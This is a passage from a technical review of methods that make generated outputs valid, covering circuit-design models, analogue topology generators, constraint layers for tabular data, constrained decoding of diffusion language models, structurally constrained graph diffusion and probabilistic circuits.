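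*Architect of the Bits World* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network only for a first draft of the wiring. A second stage then adjusts the connections to make the circuit match the truth table. To allow gradual adjustment, this stage lets signals take any value between 0 and 1 and replaces NAND with 1 − *xy*. At the end, it keeps the most probable connection for each gate input. The adjustment can get stuck, and the final rounding can introduce errors, so the result still needs a check.

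The difference between the Circuit Transformer and the quantum model isn't all due to the mask. Even without its mask, the Circuit Transformer got only 2.59% of random circuits wrong, after learning from over 13 million examples. A more recent quantum model also suggests that training matters. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) trained a model on millions of examples, then rewarded it for equivalent circuits with fewer gates. The model's mask only blocks gates on qubits that the circuit doesn't have. For original circuits of 20 to 100 gates, the share with at least one equivalent circuit among eight attempts rose from 67.7% before the rewards to 94.1% after the full training.

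A user of this model still has to find the correct attempt among the eight. Comparing full matrices is impractical at 20 qubits, so the test runs both circuits on one random input state and accepts a small difference. PyZX avoids the problem by applying only rewriting rules that preserve the circuit's function. Other researchers have trained models to choose which function-preserving rule to apply next. Those models also guarantee equivalence, but they can produce only circuits that their rules can reach.

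### Larger circuits

The Circuit Transformer could handle circuits of about 30 gates on a consumer computer. A follow-up paper, *Logic Synthesis with Generative Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), applied it to small windows inside larger circuits, replacing each window with a smaller version where possible.

A window's replacement doesn't always need to compute the same function. Suppose a window computes the XOR of *a* and *b*, but the rest of the circuit never makes both of them 1. The mask can then ignore the row for *ab* = 11, and NAND(not-a, not-b) becomes a correct replacement, with one gate instead of three. The program finds these unused rows from truth tables over all the inputs of the larger circuit, so the number of rows again grows exponentially with the number of those inputs.

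On 22 contest circuits of 12 to 95 gates, the best version of this method reduced size by an average of 30.2%, compared with 15.4% for ABC's rewriting. All the results passed ABC's equivalence check. But ABC took about 0.01 seconds per circuit, while this method took between four minutes and ten hours. The guarantee for each window doesn't automatically cover the whole circuit, because replacing a window that has several outputs can create a loop. The program therefore checks for loops after each replacement and undoes any change that causes one.

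Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GTAC*, shorten the long sequences. When a gate appears again, their encoding refers to its first appearance instead of copying it. For pieces of a multiplier circuit, this cut the average sequence from 13,678 tokens to 137. Their system produced circuits for 13 test pieces with 11 to 53 inputs, while the Circuit Transformer ran out of memory on all 13.

These circuits are only approximately correct, which is acceptable in uses such as image processing. The user sets a limit on the share of rows that may be wrong, and the mask blocks a token if the share already known to be wrong exceeds that limit. With a limit of 25%, for example, NAND(not-a, not-b) would be acceptable for XOR, because it is wrong on one row of four.

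The mask can't guarantee that circuits with many inputs stay within the error limit. The truth table for 53 inputs has about nine quadrillion rows, so above a certain number of inputs Wang and colleagues test only a random sample of rows. Setting the limit to zero wouldn't guarantee exact equivalence either, because a sample would almost certainly miss a single wrong row.

For complete large circuits, the system splits the design into pieces, generates several versions of each and combines them while checking the overall error rate. With that rate limited to 10%, it reduced the average area of seven circuits by 25%, compared with about 34% for ALSRAC, a conventional program for approximate circuits.

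## Analogue circuits that are well formed but may not work

The Circuit Transformer can test an unfinished logic circuit because every signal is 0 or 1, and a known output never changes as the circuit grows. Neither is true of analogue circuits, such as amplifiers, radio filters and power supplies, where voltages vary continuously. The designer of an analogue circuit chooses a topology (the components and the connections between them) and then a size for each component, such as a resistance of 1,000 ohms.

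In a simple voltage divider, for example, two resistors are connected in series between a 10-volt input and ground, and the output is the point between them. If both are 1,000 ohms, the output is 5 volts. If the one connected to ground is 9,000 ohms instead, the output is 9 volts, although the topology is the same. *SAFTAC* (2026), which describes a language model trained to design analogue circuits, therefore concludes that structure alone is not enough to evaluate a topology.

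A partial design also doesn't show whether the finished circuit will work. Adding a third resistor of 1,000 ohms between the divider's output and ground lowers the output from 5 volts to 3.3. Later components can break a partial circuit that works or fix one that doesn't, so a mask based on behaviour would rarely be able to rule anything out. Guo, Ho and colleagues (2026) add in *AstRL* that partial analogue circuits usually don't function at all, which leaves no performance to measure. Masks for analogue circuits enforce only structural validity, and engineers test the finished designs with SPICE, a family of programs that simulate voltages and currents.

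### Choosing values for known topologies

*ARCS* (Pathak, 2026) describes a generator that chooses component values for 32 known topologies but does not discover new ones. The user picks a template, such as a buck converter, which lowers a voltage, and specifies a target, such as turning 12 volts into 5 at a current of 1 ampere. The network then lists components and their values, such as a 100-microhenry inductor and a 22-microfarad capacitor. A program puts the values into the template, which already contains the connections.

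The basic mask alternates between allowing only component types or the end token and allowing only values. The vocabulary has 500 values, spaced about 9% apart. A stricter version allows only the types and number of components that the template requires. The strictest version also limits each value to a realistic range, such as 1 microhenry to 10 millihenries for inductors.

To separate the effect of the masks from that of training, Pathak generated 50 circuits at each level with a network whose weights were random:

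| Mask | Structurally valid | Correct component types | Average components | Time per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 269 ms |
| Alternation only | 100% | 0% | 18.6 | 125 ms |
| Alternation and template's components | 100% | 100% | 4.3 | 27 ms |
| The same with value ranges | 100% | 100% | 4.3 | 25 ms |

An untrained network has learned nothing about circuits, so the rise from 0% to 100% comes entirely from the mask. The rise is therefore not evidence of what a trained network has learned.

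The second row also shows how weak structural validity can be. Every output alternated correctly between components and values, but none had the right components for its template. The vocabulary has 20 component types, so a network that picked among these and the end token with equal probability would list 20 components on average, close to the 18.6 in the test.

With a trained network and the template mask, 72.5% of the circuits for 80 specifications gave physically plausible results in simulation. When the system generated three candidates and kept the one with the highest network confidence, the figure rose to 85%. Generating more candidates didn't help. With 50, the network's confidence was higher, but only 82.5% of the chosen circuits passed. A caption in the paper gives 100% for both structural and simulation validity with the mask, but the tables do not support the simulation figure.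 Pathak also lists as a limitation that simulation validity still depends on the values the network chooses.

The standard for plausible results is low. For example, a power converter's efficiency must not be negative, but its output can miss the target voltage. In a separate test across all 32 templates, a single set of values drawn at random within the template's limits passed 91.4% of the time. That test was probably easier than another comparison, in which even the best of 200 random draws passed only 81.2% of the time. Still, much of the simulation validity seems to come from the templates.

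A mask that enforced simulation validity would be very slow. The 200 random draws took 58.8 seconds to simulate, so testing all 500 values for the last component would take about two and a half minutes at the same rate. All 500 might fail, and values for earlier components couldn't be simulated at all because the circuit would still be incomplete. Pathak got much better results by checking finished circuits. Two other networks produced four candidates each, the system simulated all eight and kept the best, and 99.9% of the chosen circuits passed.

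### Choosing the connections

Generators that design their own topologies can make errors that a template rules out, such as leaving a pin unconnected or joining the power supply directly to ground. *AnalogGenie* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small transformer, without a grammar mask, on 3,350 topologies, mostly from textbooks. Each pin of each component has its own token, and a circuit is written as a walk that starts and ends at ground and follows every connection once in each direction. Only 1% of the outputs were valid when the model was trained on one walk per circuit, compared with 73.5% when it was trained on about 70 different walks per circuit. Further training on feedback from human experts raised this to 93.2%.

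In *AnalogToBi*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) sought high validity without the experts. Their system represents a circuit as a bipartite graph, with one kind of node for devices, such as resistors and transistors, and another for nets, the electrical points where devices meet. Every link joins a device to a net and is labelled with the pin that makes the connection.

The voltage divider has two devices (R1 and R2) and three nets (ground, output and input). One walk through it goes from ground through R1, output and R2 to input, then back through R2, output and R1 to ground. The model writes a pin token each time the walk passes between a device and a net.

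The mask is a state machine based on the last two tokens. After a net it allows only a pin, and after that only a device that has such a pin. Another pin must follow the device, and then a net. The system also records the connections so far to stop one pin from joining two different nets. It allows the end token only when the walk has returned to ground, every device has all its pins connected, and every internal net joins at least two devices. In the divider, the model couldn't stop at the first R2, because the walk would not be back at ground and one pin of R2 would be unconnected.

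The user also supplies a token for the type of circuit, such as amplifier or oscillator. With this token and the mask, 97.8% of the outputs were valid, compared with 73.5% for AnalogGenie without expert feedback, or 75.6% when Kim and colleagues reran it. *AnalogGenie-Lite* (Gao, Cao and Zhang, 2025) had meanwhile introduced a more compact encoding. Kim and colleagues list 97.0% of its outputs as valid, but that result used expert feedback.

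A validity rate also counts valid circuits copied from the training data. In the rerun, 39.6% of AnalogGenie's outputs matched a training sequence exactly, and only 26.0% were both valid and new. For AnalogToBi, no output was an exact match, and 89.9% were both valid and new. Part of the difference comes from randomly renumbering the devices in the training circuits, which makes sequences harder to memorize.

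### Why the grammar does not give 100%

The grammar contributed less to the 97.8% than one might expect. These are the validity rates before Kim and colleagues added the renumbering, which left the final figure unchanged:

| | No circuit type | With circuit type |
|---|---|---|
| No grammar mask | 53.6% | 55.6% |
| Grammar mask | 61.8% | 97.8% |

The mask alone added 8.2 points and the circuit type alone added only two, but adding the circuit type to the mask contributed another 36.

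According to the appendix, a run can still fail under the mask. Generation stops at 1,024 tokens, even if the circuit is unfinished. It also stops if the mask blocks every token, for instance because earlier connections have used up the pins the walk needs. The system then marks the circuit as invalid. The mask is unsound because it allows these dead ends.

If the end-token rule works as described, a circuit that ends normally has already passed the checks on pins and nets, so most failures are probably unfinished circuits. Specifying the circuit type doesn't make the rules stricter. It probably helps because it gives the network more information about what to build, which makes it less likely to reach a dead end. The 97.8% therefore depends on training, unlike the 100% in the random-weights test of ARCS. AnalogToBi may still be valid by construction in the strict sense, which covers only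 completed objects, but this would be of little use if the network had not learned to finish its circuits.

Kim and colleagues count a circuit as valid if it converts to a SPICE netlist without errors, and they acknowledge that a valid circuit may not work. They simulated an amplifier, a comparator, an oscillator and a voltage regulator from the model's output, using default component sizes, and all four worked. But they had picked promising topologies by hand, so the result doesn't show how often the model produces a working circuit.

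### From a valid netlist to a working circuit

Guo and colleagues measured each stage separately. Their system, AstRL, starts from a fragment of three to seven transistors and adds connections one at a time. A mask blocks illegal additions, such as a direct link between two nets. The network learns by imitating expert designs and by reinforcement learning, which rewards circuits that simulate successfully and meet their specifications.

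| Task | Valid netlist | Simulates successfully | Meets all specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring oscillator | 100% | 90.1% | 13.6% |
| Comparator | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Amplifier | 100% | 98.7% | 65.2% |

The ring oscillator had to run within 10% of 4.75 gigahertz, and few designs met this and the other requirements. When Guo and colleagues left out the imitation of expert designs, every ring-oscillator netlist was still valid, but none simulated successfully.

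Removing the mask did not change either figure for this task. The netlists stayed valid because the program that builds the circuit ignores any illegal addition, so the mask was a second safeguard. The mask still affected learning, probably because it kept the network from wasting attempts on moves that had no effect. On the amplifier task, the version without a mask produced no valid netlists.

Reaching the high simulation rates took between about five and eleven days of training per task. Once the network often produced working designs, simulation took up most of the training time.

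### What counts as a valid circuit

Papers in this area use "valid" to mean quite different things. *cktFormer* (Dodampegama, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point checklist for a generator that predicts components with one network and connections with another. *EXPLORE* (2026), which adds guided search to existing generators, tests only for missing pins and short circuits. *LaMAGIC2* (2025) instead measures whether power converters come close enough to their target specifications, and *LOADBench* (2026) checks whether a generator can produce topologies that match established designs.

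| Source | Name of the measure | What a circuit must do | Simulation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak | Structural validity | Follow the component and value pattern | no |
| *EXPLORE* | Validity | Have all pins connected and no short circuits | no |
| Dodampegama and colleagues | Validity | Be connected, include a power source, use the power ports correctly, and have no short circuits or floating parts | no |
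| Kim and colleagues | Validity | Convert to a SPICE netlist without errors | no |
| *LOADBench* | Structural match | Have the same devices and connections as a reference design | no |
| Gao and colleagues | Validity | Run in a simulator with default component sizes | yes |
| Pathak | Simulation validity | Give physically plausible results | yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Simulation validity | Complete the task's simulation tests with normal results | yes |
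| *LaMAGIC2* | Success | Meet the target specifications within a tolerance | yes |
| *SAFTAC* | Success | Pass the structural checks and meet the specifications | yes |

These conditions can't be ranked simply from weak to strong. A new amplifier could meet every specification without matching any of the reference designs in *LOADBench*. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) makes a similar point about structural checks and simulators. A simulator will run a circuit in which both ends of a resistor connect to the same net, although the resistor does nothing. It may reject a circuit in which every pin is connected but some net connects only to capacitors, because it can't compute a starting voltage for that net.

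Small differences between published validity rates mean little when the rates come from different tests. Dodampegama and colleagues compare their 76.0% validity with AnalogGenie's 73.5%, but the first figure comes from a checklist and the second from a simulator. Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by rerunning AnalogGenie and scoring it with their own test.

The choice of test can matter far more than this. When Guo and colleagues tested the version of AnalogGenie without expert feedback on their amplifier task, only 0.56% of its circuits simulated successfully, even after a program had optimized the component sizes. They expect expert feedback would have raised this rate. Their task was also much narrower than the original one. AnalogGenie generates many types of circuit, and a working oscillator would fail a test for amplifiers.

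## Enforcing validity when the whole object is produced together

The masks in the earlier sections work because tokens are generated in order. When the sampler chooses a token, the earlier ones are already fixed, so it can block any choice that conflicts with them. Many generators produce every part of an object at once, so there are no fixed parts to check the others against.

The only two balanced strings of four brackets are `(())` and `()()`. Both start with `(`, end with `)`, and have one bracket of each kind in the middle. A separate mask for each position can fix the first and last brackets, but it must allow either bracket in the second and third positions. If the network draws the middle brackets independently by fair coin flips, half of the strings will be `((()` or `()))`, which are unbalanced.

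Diffusion and flow matching, the usual methods for generating images, refine a complete draft over many steps. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns real examples into noise, so it can turn fresh noise into a new example. In flow matching, each training step picks a noise point x₀, a real example x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, and computes the point x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ on the line between them. Given x_t and t, the network learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the example. A new sample starts at random noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until t = 1. Every number in the draft can change at every step, so an unfinished draft is not a prefix of the final output.

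Training such a model only on valid examples doesn't guarantee that its outputs are valid. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) trained a model only on points inside two separate regions, and only 98.74% of the model's samples fell inside them. A smooth flow takes neighbouring starting points to neighbouring end points, so it can't split one cloud of noise into two separate pieces, and some samples have to land in the gap between the regions.

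### Keeping two numbers in order

A generator of taxi records, for example, might output a pick-up time a and a drop-off time b, in minutes, where b must not be less than a. There are three common ways to enforce this.

Reparameterization changes what the network outputs. The network produces numbers that can take any value, and a fixed formula turns them into a valid object. Softmax does this for proportions, just as it turns a language model's logits into probabilities. For ordered values, the formula adds up positive steps:

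x₁ = z₁, x₂ = x₁ + softplus(z₂), x₃ = x₂ + softplus(z₃), …

Here softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), which is positive for every z. The taxi generator outputs a and z, and the formula sets b = a + softplus(z).

A constraint layer corrects the network's outputs one at a time, in a fixed order. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) introduced one for tabular data whose rules are linear inequalities. For each value xᵢ, the layer computes a lower limit ℓᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ from the values it has already corrected, then replaces xᵢ with min(max(xᵢ, ℓᵢ), uᵢ). In the taxi example, it keeps the pick-up time a and replaces the drop-off time b with max(b, a).

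Projection moves the whole record x to the nearest valid point, the y in V that minimizes the distance ‖x − y‖. If b is less than a, this sets both times to their average, (a + b)/2.

The table applies all three to the same raw outputs. For reparameterization, z is the difference between the two raw times.

| Raw pick-up, drop-off | Reparameterization | Constraint layer | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
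| 10, 6 | 10, 10.02 | 10, 10 | 8, 8 |
| 10, 9 | 10, 10.31 | 10, 10 | 9.5, 9.5 |
| 10, 14 | 10, 14.02 | 10, 14 | 10, 14 |

The constraint layer and projection both move invalid records onto the boundary. If the raw durations follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, about 31% are negative, and all of these trips end up with a duration of zero. With reparameterization, the same 31% last less than 42 seconds, but their durations still differ, and training can lengthen them by raising z.

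With more rules, a constraint layer could fix one value and leave no valid choice for another. Suppose trips must also end by midnight, minute 1,440. If the layer accepts a pick-up time of 1,450, no drop-off time is valid. The layer therefore derives extra inequalities in advance, using a procedure called Fourier–Motzkin elimination. Combining a ≤ b with b ≤ 1,440 gives a ≤ 1,440, so the layer lowers the pick-up time before setting the drop-off time. This ensures that the values fixed so far always allow valid values for the rest.

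Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extended the layer to rules with alternatives, which can split the valid region into separate pieces. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives an example of such a rule: if the sum of two values is above 10, the difference between two other values must be below 5.

Projection can also handle curved regions, but finding the nearest point may then require an iterative solver, and there may be several nearest points. For example, every point on a circle is equally close to its centre. *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) proves that projection can recover the intended distribution exactly when the constraints are linear and the model has learned a suitably noisy version of the data. Projection doesn't recover that distribution in general, and *Predict-Project-Renoise*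 (2026) warns that repeated projection can bias a diffusion sampler. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (2025) traces part of the distortion to projecting noisy drafts onto the region meant for finished objects.

*PolyFlow* (2026) avoids projection when the valid region has flat sides and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each sample starts within the largest ball that fits inside the region, and the updates keep it in the region.

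### Valid records with unrealistic values

A record can satisfy every rule and still look nothing like real data. Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, compared the three methods using the amount by which each rule holds, which they call its margin. For the rule b > a, the margin is b − a, the trip's duration.

They trained generative adversarial networks on several datasets, including New York taxi records and Alchemy, a collection of molecular properties. One of Alchemy's rules is that a molecule's internal energy must be higher at room temperature than at absolute zero. They compared generated margins with real ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

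| Method | Alchemy: valid | Alchemy: margin distance | Taxi: valid | Taxi: margin distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5.3% | 0.539 | 25.3% | 0.346 |
| Projection afterwards | 100% | 0.664 | 48.3% | 0.345 |
| Constraint layer | 100% | 1.000 | 100% | 0.574 |
| Reparameterization | 100% | 0.040 | 100% | 0.099 |

The constraint layer gave nearly every taxi trip a duration of almost zero. Because the layer was active during training, the generator was under little pressure to put the timestamps in the right order itself. The second network, which judges whether records look real, could hardly detect the error, because real trips lasted minutes while the timestamps covered a month. The statistics for each column also looked normal.

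Avoiding the boundary explains only part of reparameterization's advantage. Upreti and Belle also gave the judging network the free numbers, such as z, instead of the finished record. When they gave it finished records, the margin distance rose from 0.040 to 0.838 on Alchemy and from 0.099 to 0.340 on the taxi data. For the constraint layer, replacing the drop-off column with a duration column cut the distance on the taxi data from 0.574 to 0.134. Much of the layer's poor result there therefore came from how the data represented the trips.

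Reparameterization did worse than the constraint layer on five of the six datasets in an earlier benchmark. Many margins in those datasets are whole numbers or take one value very often, and a smooth formula spreads them over a continuous range. Upreti and Belle's final method chooses between reparameterization and the constraint layer for each variable. It beat the constraint layer on three of the six datasets and tied on the others.

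Rounding can also break these guarantees. To satisfy the strict rule b > a, the constraint layer adds a tiny amount to values on the boundary. The default amount, 10⁻¹², was lost to rounding when added to large numbers, and every record failed the check until Upreti and Belle increased it. They also fixed a bug in the layer's elimination step. Rounding may also explain why only 48.3% of the projected taxi records were valid, since exact projection would satisfy every rule that allows equality.

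### Why penalties and guidance do not guarantee validity

A less demanding approach adds a penalty for invalid outputs to the training objective. Upreti and Belle's earlier system, a logic tensor network combined with a generative adversarial network (LTN-GAN), gives each rule a truth value between 0 and 1 and rewards the generator for raising it. For the rule b > a, the truth value is 1/(1 + e^(−(b−a)/s)), where s sets how sharply the value changes around b = a.

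They argue that this can't enforce rules with small margins. Suppose a generator has learned realistic pick-up and drop-off times for a whole month, but not which ones belong together. In most of its records, the two times are days apart. The truth value is then almost exactly 0 or 1, and a small change in b barely changes it, so the generator doesn't learn whether to raise or lower b. Only records with b − a within about s of zero are useful for training.

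If s is about equal to a typical spread in duration, the useful share is roughly 1/R, where R is the spread of the timestamps divided by the spread of the durations. R is about 1,100 for taxi durations and 90,000 for Alchemy's internal-energy rule. In the tests, Alchemy's ordering rules held 58% of the time on average with the penalty and 49% without it.

This argument applies to scores that level off. The penalty max(0, a − b) keeps growing with the size of the violation, so it always gives the generator a direction to move in, although it still doesn't make the durations realistic. Upreti and Belle give another argument that covers every penalty. Some rules are equations, such as "departure time equals scheduled time plus delay". A generator whose outputs vary continuously in every direction satisfies an equation exactly with probability zero, however long it trains. Rejection fails for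 the same reason, but reparameterization can compute the departure time from the other two values.

*Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling* (Baheri, 2026) combines guidance during sampling with a penalty that grows with the violation. The penalty ℓ(x) is zero for valid points and positive for others. For the rule x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, it is max(0, −(x₁ + x₂)). In the later steps of sampling, the method replaces the network's predicted velocity v with v − η∇ℓ(x), where η sets the strength of the correction. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) points in the direction in which the violation grows fastest, so subtracting it pushes the sample towards the valid region.

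These are the shares of invalid samples in three two-dimensional tests:

| Valid region | Flow matching alone | With penalty | With penalty and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side of a line | 2.20% | 2.00% | 0.40% |
| A ring | 5.65% | 3.45% | 1.20% |
| Outside three circles | 1.70% | 2.50% | 0.70% |

In a separate test of a linear rule in 100 dimensions, the penalty and guidance together cut violations from 14.8% to 0.1%. The penalty's contribution is hard to judge. As printed, its formula uses points on the line between noise and data, which don't depend on the network's weights, so the penalty couldn't affect training. But in another experiment, a stronger penalty cut violations from 1.78% to zero, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

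Guidance has no effect on a point that is still valid, even if the point is about to cross the boundary. Suppose a point is 0.02 inside the boundary before the last step and moves outward at a speed of 5. A step of length 0.01 takes it 0.03 outside, and no later step can bring it back. The network could also have weights that overpower any fixed push, so the method doesn't make outputs valid by construction.

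Stronger guidance can also distort the results. In the three-circle test, the penalty and guidance roughly doubled the measured difference between the samples and the target distribution. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tradeoff between satisfying constraints and sample quality. It builds on a method whose guidance becomes infinitely strong as the noise disappears. In theory, this puts every sample in the valid region, but a computer can only apply finite guidance.

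### Text with gaps

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of these tokens and leaves the other positions blank. A mask therefore has to determine whether all the remaining blanks can be filled to produce a valid text.

Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, developed a test for whether the gaps in a partial text can be filled to make a text that the grammar accepts. For example, the C++ fragment `int □() { □2;}`, where each □ is a gap, passes because it can become `int main() {return 2;}`. The test builds a finite automaton that accepts every text that filling the gaps could produce, then checks whether the grammar also accepts any of them.

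In the grammar for parenthesized sums, the partial text `1)□` should fail. The automaton for this text starts in state 0, moves to state 1 on `1` and to state 2 on `)`, and accepts anything after that. The program computes which grammar symbols can take the automaton from one state to another. A number can take it from 0 to 1, and so can a term or a sum, since a number by itself is both. A longer sum would need a `+` next, but state 1 accepts only `)`. A sum in parentheses can't start at state 0, which accepts only `1`. So no sum can take the automaton from 0 to 2, and the sampler rejects the token that led to this text.

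In the worst case, the number of grammar rules to consider grows with the cube of the number of states. The program builds combinations only as needed, which lets it skip at least 98% of the rules.

The test assumes that each gap can have any length, but the model has a fixed number of blanks. Like the bracket sampler that ignores the length limit, the test can therefore accept a text that has too little room for a valid completion. The model can also keep proposing tokens that the test rejects. After 100 rejections, the program stops using the model and fills the gaps with a random valid completion found by the search.

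| Model and task | Valid: no test | Valid: test only | Valid: with random completion | Correct: no test | Correct: test only | Correct: with random completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B, C++ | 40.5% | 58.7% | 99.4% | 6.6% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamCoder 7B, C++ | 11.0% | 19.0% | 99.2% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Dream 7B, JSON | 22.7% | 45.4% | 100% | 7.4% | 11.5% | 14.4% |
| LLaDA 8B, JSON | 77.6% | 88.8% | 100% | 43.1% | 49.3% | 49.3% |

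Random completion made another 80% of DreamCoder's C++ programs valid but only another 0.3% correct. Nearly all of the programs' validity came from the search for a completion, which uses the grammar but no information about the task.

### Drawing every gap at once

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes a method that avoids rejections by drawing all the blanks together. Suppose the first and last of four brackets are certain to be `(` and `)`, and a network gives `(` a probability of 0.6 in the second position and 0.7 in the third. If the middle two are drawn independently, `(())` has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and `()()` has 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The remaining 0.54 goes to unbalanced strings. The method draws only balanced strings and keeps their relative probabilities, so `(())` appears 39% of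 the time and `()()` 61%.

The method first works backwards, adding up the probabilities of all valid endings for each position and automaton state. It then chooses tokens from left to right, multiplying each token's probability by the total for the valid endings that can follow it. Without these totals, an ordinary left-to-right mask would produce `(())` 60% of the time.

The sampler keeps some tokens from the text it has drawn and blanks the rest. This can't lead to a dead end, because the text was valid, so the removed tokens are one valid way to fill the blanks. Each draw follows the network's predictions for that step exactly, restricted to the valid set, but the complete run doesn't reproduce the model's conditional distribution, which Dang and Ermon describe as intractable to sample from exactly.

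They tested the method on Dream 7B. "Greedy" means the sampler takes the most probable tokens, and "random" means it draws tokens according to their probabilities.

| Task | Valid without the method | Correct without the method | Correct with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls in JSON, greedy | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Tool calls in JSON, random | 31.2% | 22.3% | 69.0% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, greedy | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
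| Countdown, greedy | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Database queries, greedy | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |

The method made every output valid, but the gain in correct answers depended on how much of the task the automaton covered. In Countdown, where the model has to reach a target number using arithmetic on three given numbers, the automaton checks the arithmetic and the target, so every valid output is correct. The Sudoku automaton checks only the format and the digits already filled in, but apparently the model could solve most of the puzzles once it met these constraints. For database queries, more than a quarter of the original outputs were invalid, but making them all valid hardly increased the number of correct answers.

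The backward calculation normally goes through the text one position at a time, and this more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon reduced the extra time to 4% by repeatedly splitting the text in half, so that a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

The method needs a finite automaton, so it can't enforce nesting to unlimited depth. Some automata are also too large to use, such as one for all the rules of Sudoku, which would be exponentially larger than the one in the test. For database queries, Dang and Ermon used a smaller automaton that can accept the same text by several routes. Texts with more routes get extra weight, so the proportions in which texts are generated are only approximate. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) continues the work on context-free grammars for these models. According to Dang and Ermon, it uses the network's predictions for the other blanks when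 checking a proposed token, but still relies on rejection.

### Graphs whose noise only removes edges

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, and ordinary noise can both add and remove edges. *Generative Modelling of Structurally Constrained Graphs* (Madeira, Vignac and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConStruct, a diffusion method whose noise only removes edges. The method suits any property that removing edges cannot break, such as having no cycles or being planar (drawable on a flat surface without crossing edges), because if the training graphs have the property, all their noisy versions do too.

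Generation starts from a graph with no edges and adds edges over many steps. At each step, the network proposes new edges, and a program adds them one by one in random order, skipping any that would break the required property. For example, if the property is having no cycles and the network proposes all three sides of a triangle, the program adds the first two and skips the third. The graph therefore has the property at every step, whatever the network's weights.

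The program never has to test an edge twice. If an edge would create a cycle, it would still create one after other edges are added, so the program blocks it for the rest of the run. Madeira and colleagues measured a 9% increase in running time. *Graph Guided Diffusion* (2025) nevertheless calls the procedure computationally demanding, and the running time does depend on how quickly a program can test the property. The random order also makes the usual lower bound on a graph's likelihood under the model intractable.

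On a test set of connected planar graphs, all of ConStruct's outputs were valid, compared with 76.4% for a similar model without the constraint. On graphs of cells in breast cancer tissue with many immune structures, the constraint raised the share of planar outputs from 8.4% to 100%.

On trees, by contrast, ConStruct produced fewer valid outputs than the unconstrained model (83.0% compared with 91.6%), although none of its outputs had a cycle. A tree must also be connected, and the method can't enforce this because removing an edge can disconnect a graph. Madeira and colleagues note that the method could run in reverse, starting with every edge and removing some, to keep properties that survive the addition of edges. Connectedness is one of these, but the absence of cycles isn't, so neither direction can guarantee a tree.

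Molecules are difficult for a similar reason, because valence depends on both the type of atom and its bonds. Madeira and colleagues leave such combined rules to later work. An earlier method, PRODIGY, moves drafts towards the nearest valid graph and can enforce some molecular rules. Because full projection can destabilize generation (*Prior-Informed Flow Matching for Graph Reconstruction*, 2026), PRODIGY moves only part of the way at each step and so doesn't guarantee validity. *Feasible Flow Matching for Graph Reconstruction via Within-Sampling Primal-Dual Guidance* (2026) adjusts the strength of the guidance during sampling according to predicted violations, which makes valid graphs much more common but doesn't guarantee them.

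Ji, Roy and Garg (2026), in *Exact Topological Compliance*, consider a requirement that adding or removing edges can break. The user specifies a persistence diagram, which records when separate parts appear and merge and when cycles form as a program builds a graph in stages. Their first method follows these stages and makes random choices that match the diagram so far. Every graph it finishes is correct, and it can produce every correct graph, but it sometimes gets stuck because the diagram requires another cycle and there is nowhere left to add an edge. They prove that any such stage-by-stage method must either risk these dead ends or exclude some choices that match the diagram so far. Their second method gives the whole problem to a constraint solver, which considers all the stages together.

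## Distributions with the constraint built into their structure

Most of the methods so far start with a distribution that includes invalid objects, then block or correct its outputs. A distribution can instead be structured to give invalid objects zero probability, usually by using a probabilistic circuit, the network of sums and products mentioned in the opening section.

### Sums and products

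A probabilistic circuit has three kinds of node. A leaf gives the distribution of one variable, such as 0.3 for "B is true" and 0.7 for "B is false". A product node multiplies the values of the nodes directly below it, and a sum node takes a weighted average of the values directly below it. To find the probability of an object, a program looks up the probability of each variable's value at the leaves, then works upwards to the top node.

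A circuit is decomposable if the parts below each product node involve separate variables. Suppose a product node multiplies f(a) by g(b), and we want the total over both values of b. Only g depends on b, so the total is f(a) times the sum of g's values, which is 1. At a sum node, the total is the weighted average of the totals below it. A program can therefore compute a marginal probability, the probability of some variables' values whatever the others are, by setting every leaf for an unwanted variable to 1 and evaluating the circuit once. With 50 unwanted yes-or-no variables, adding up the combinations one by one would take about a quadrillion steps. Dividing one marginal by another gives a conditional probability.

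The shortcut fails if two factors share a variable. If f(b) and g(b) each equal 0.5 for both values of b, the total of their products is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but the product of their totals is 1. The shortcut also requires smoothness, meaning that all branches of a sum node involve the same variables.

A circuit is deterministic if at most one branch of each sum node is nonzero for any complete object. Determinism lets a program find the most probable object by taking the largest branch at each sum node, though computing marginals doesn't require it. Determinism also makes learning simple because each training example follows a single route through the circuit.

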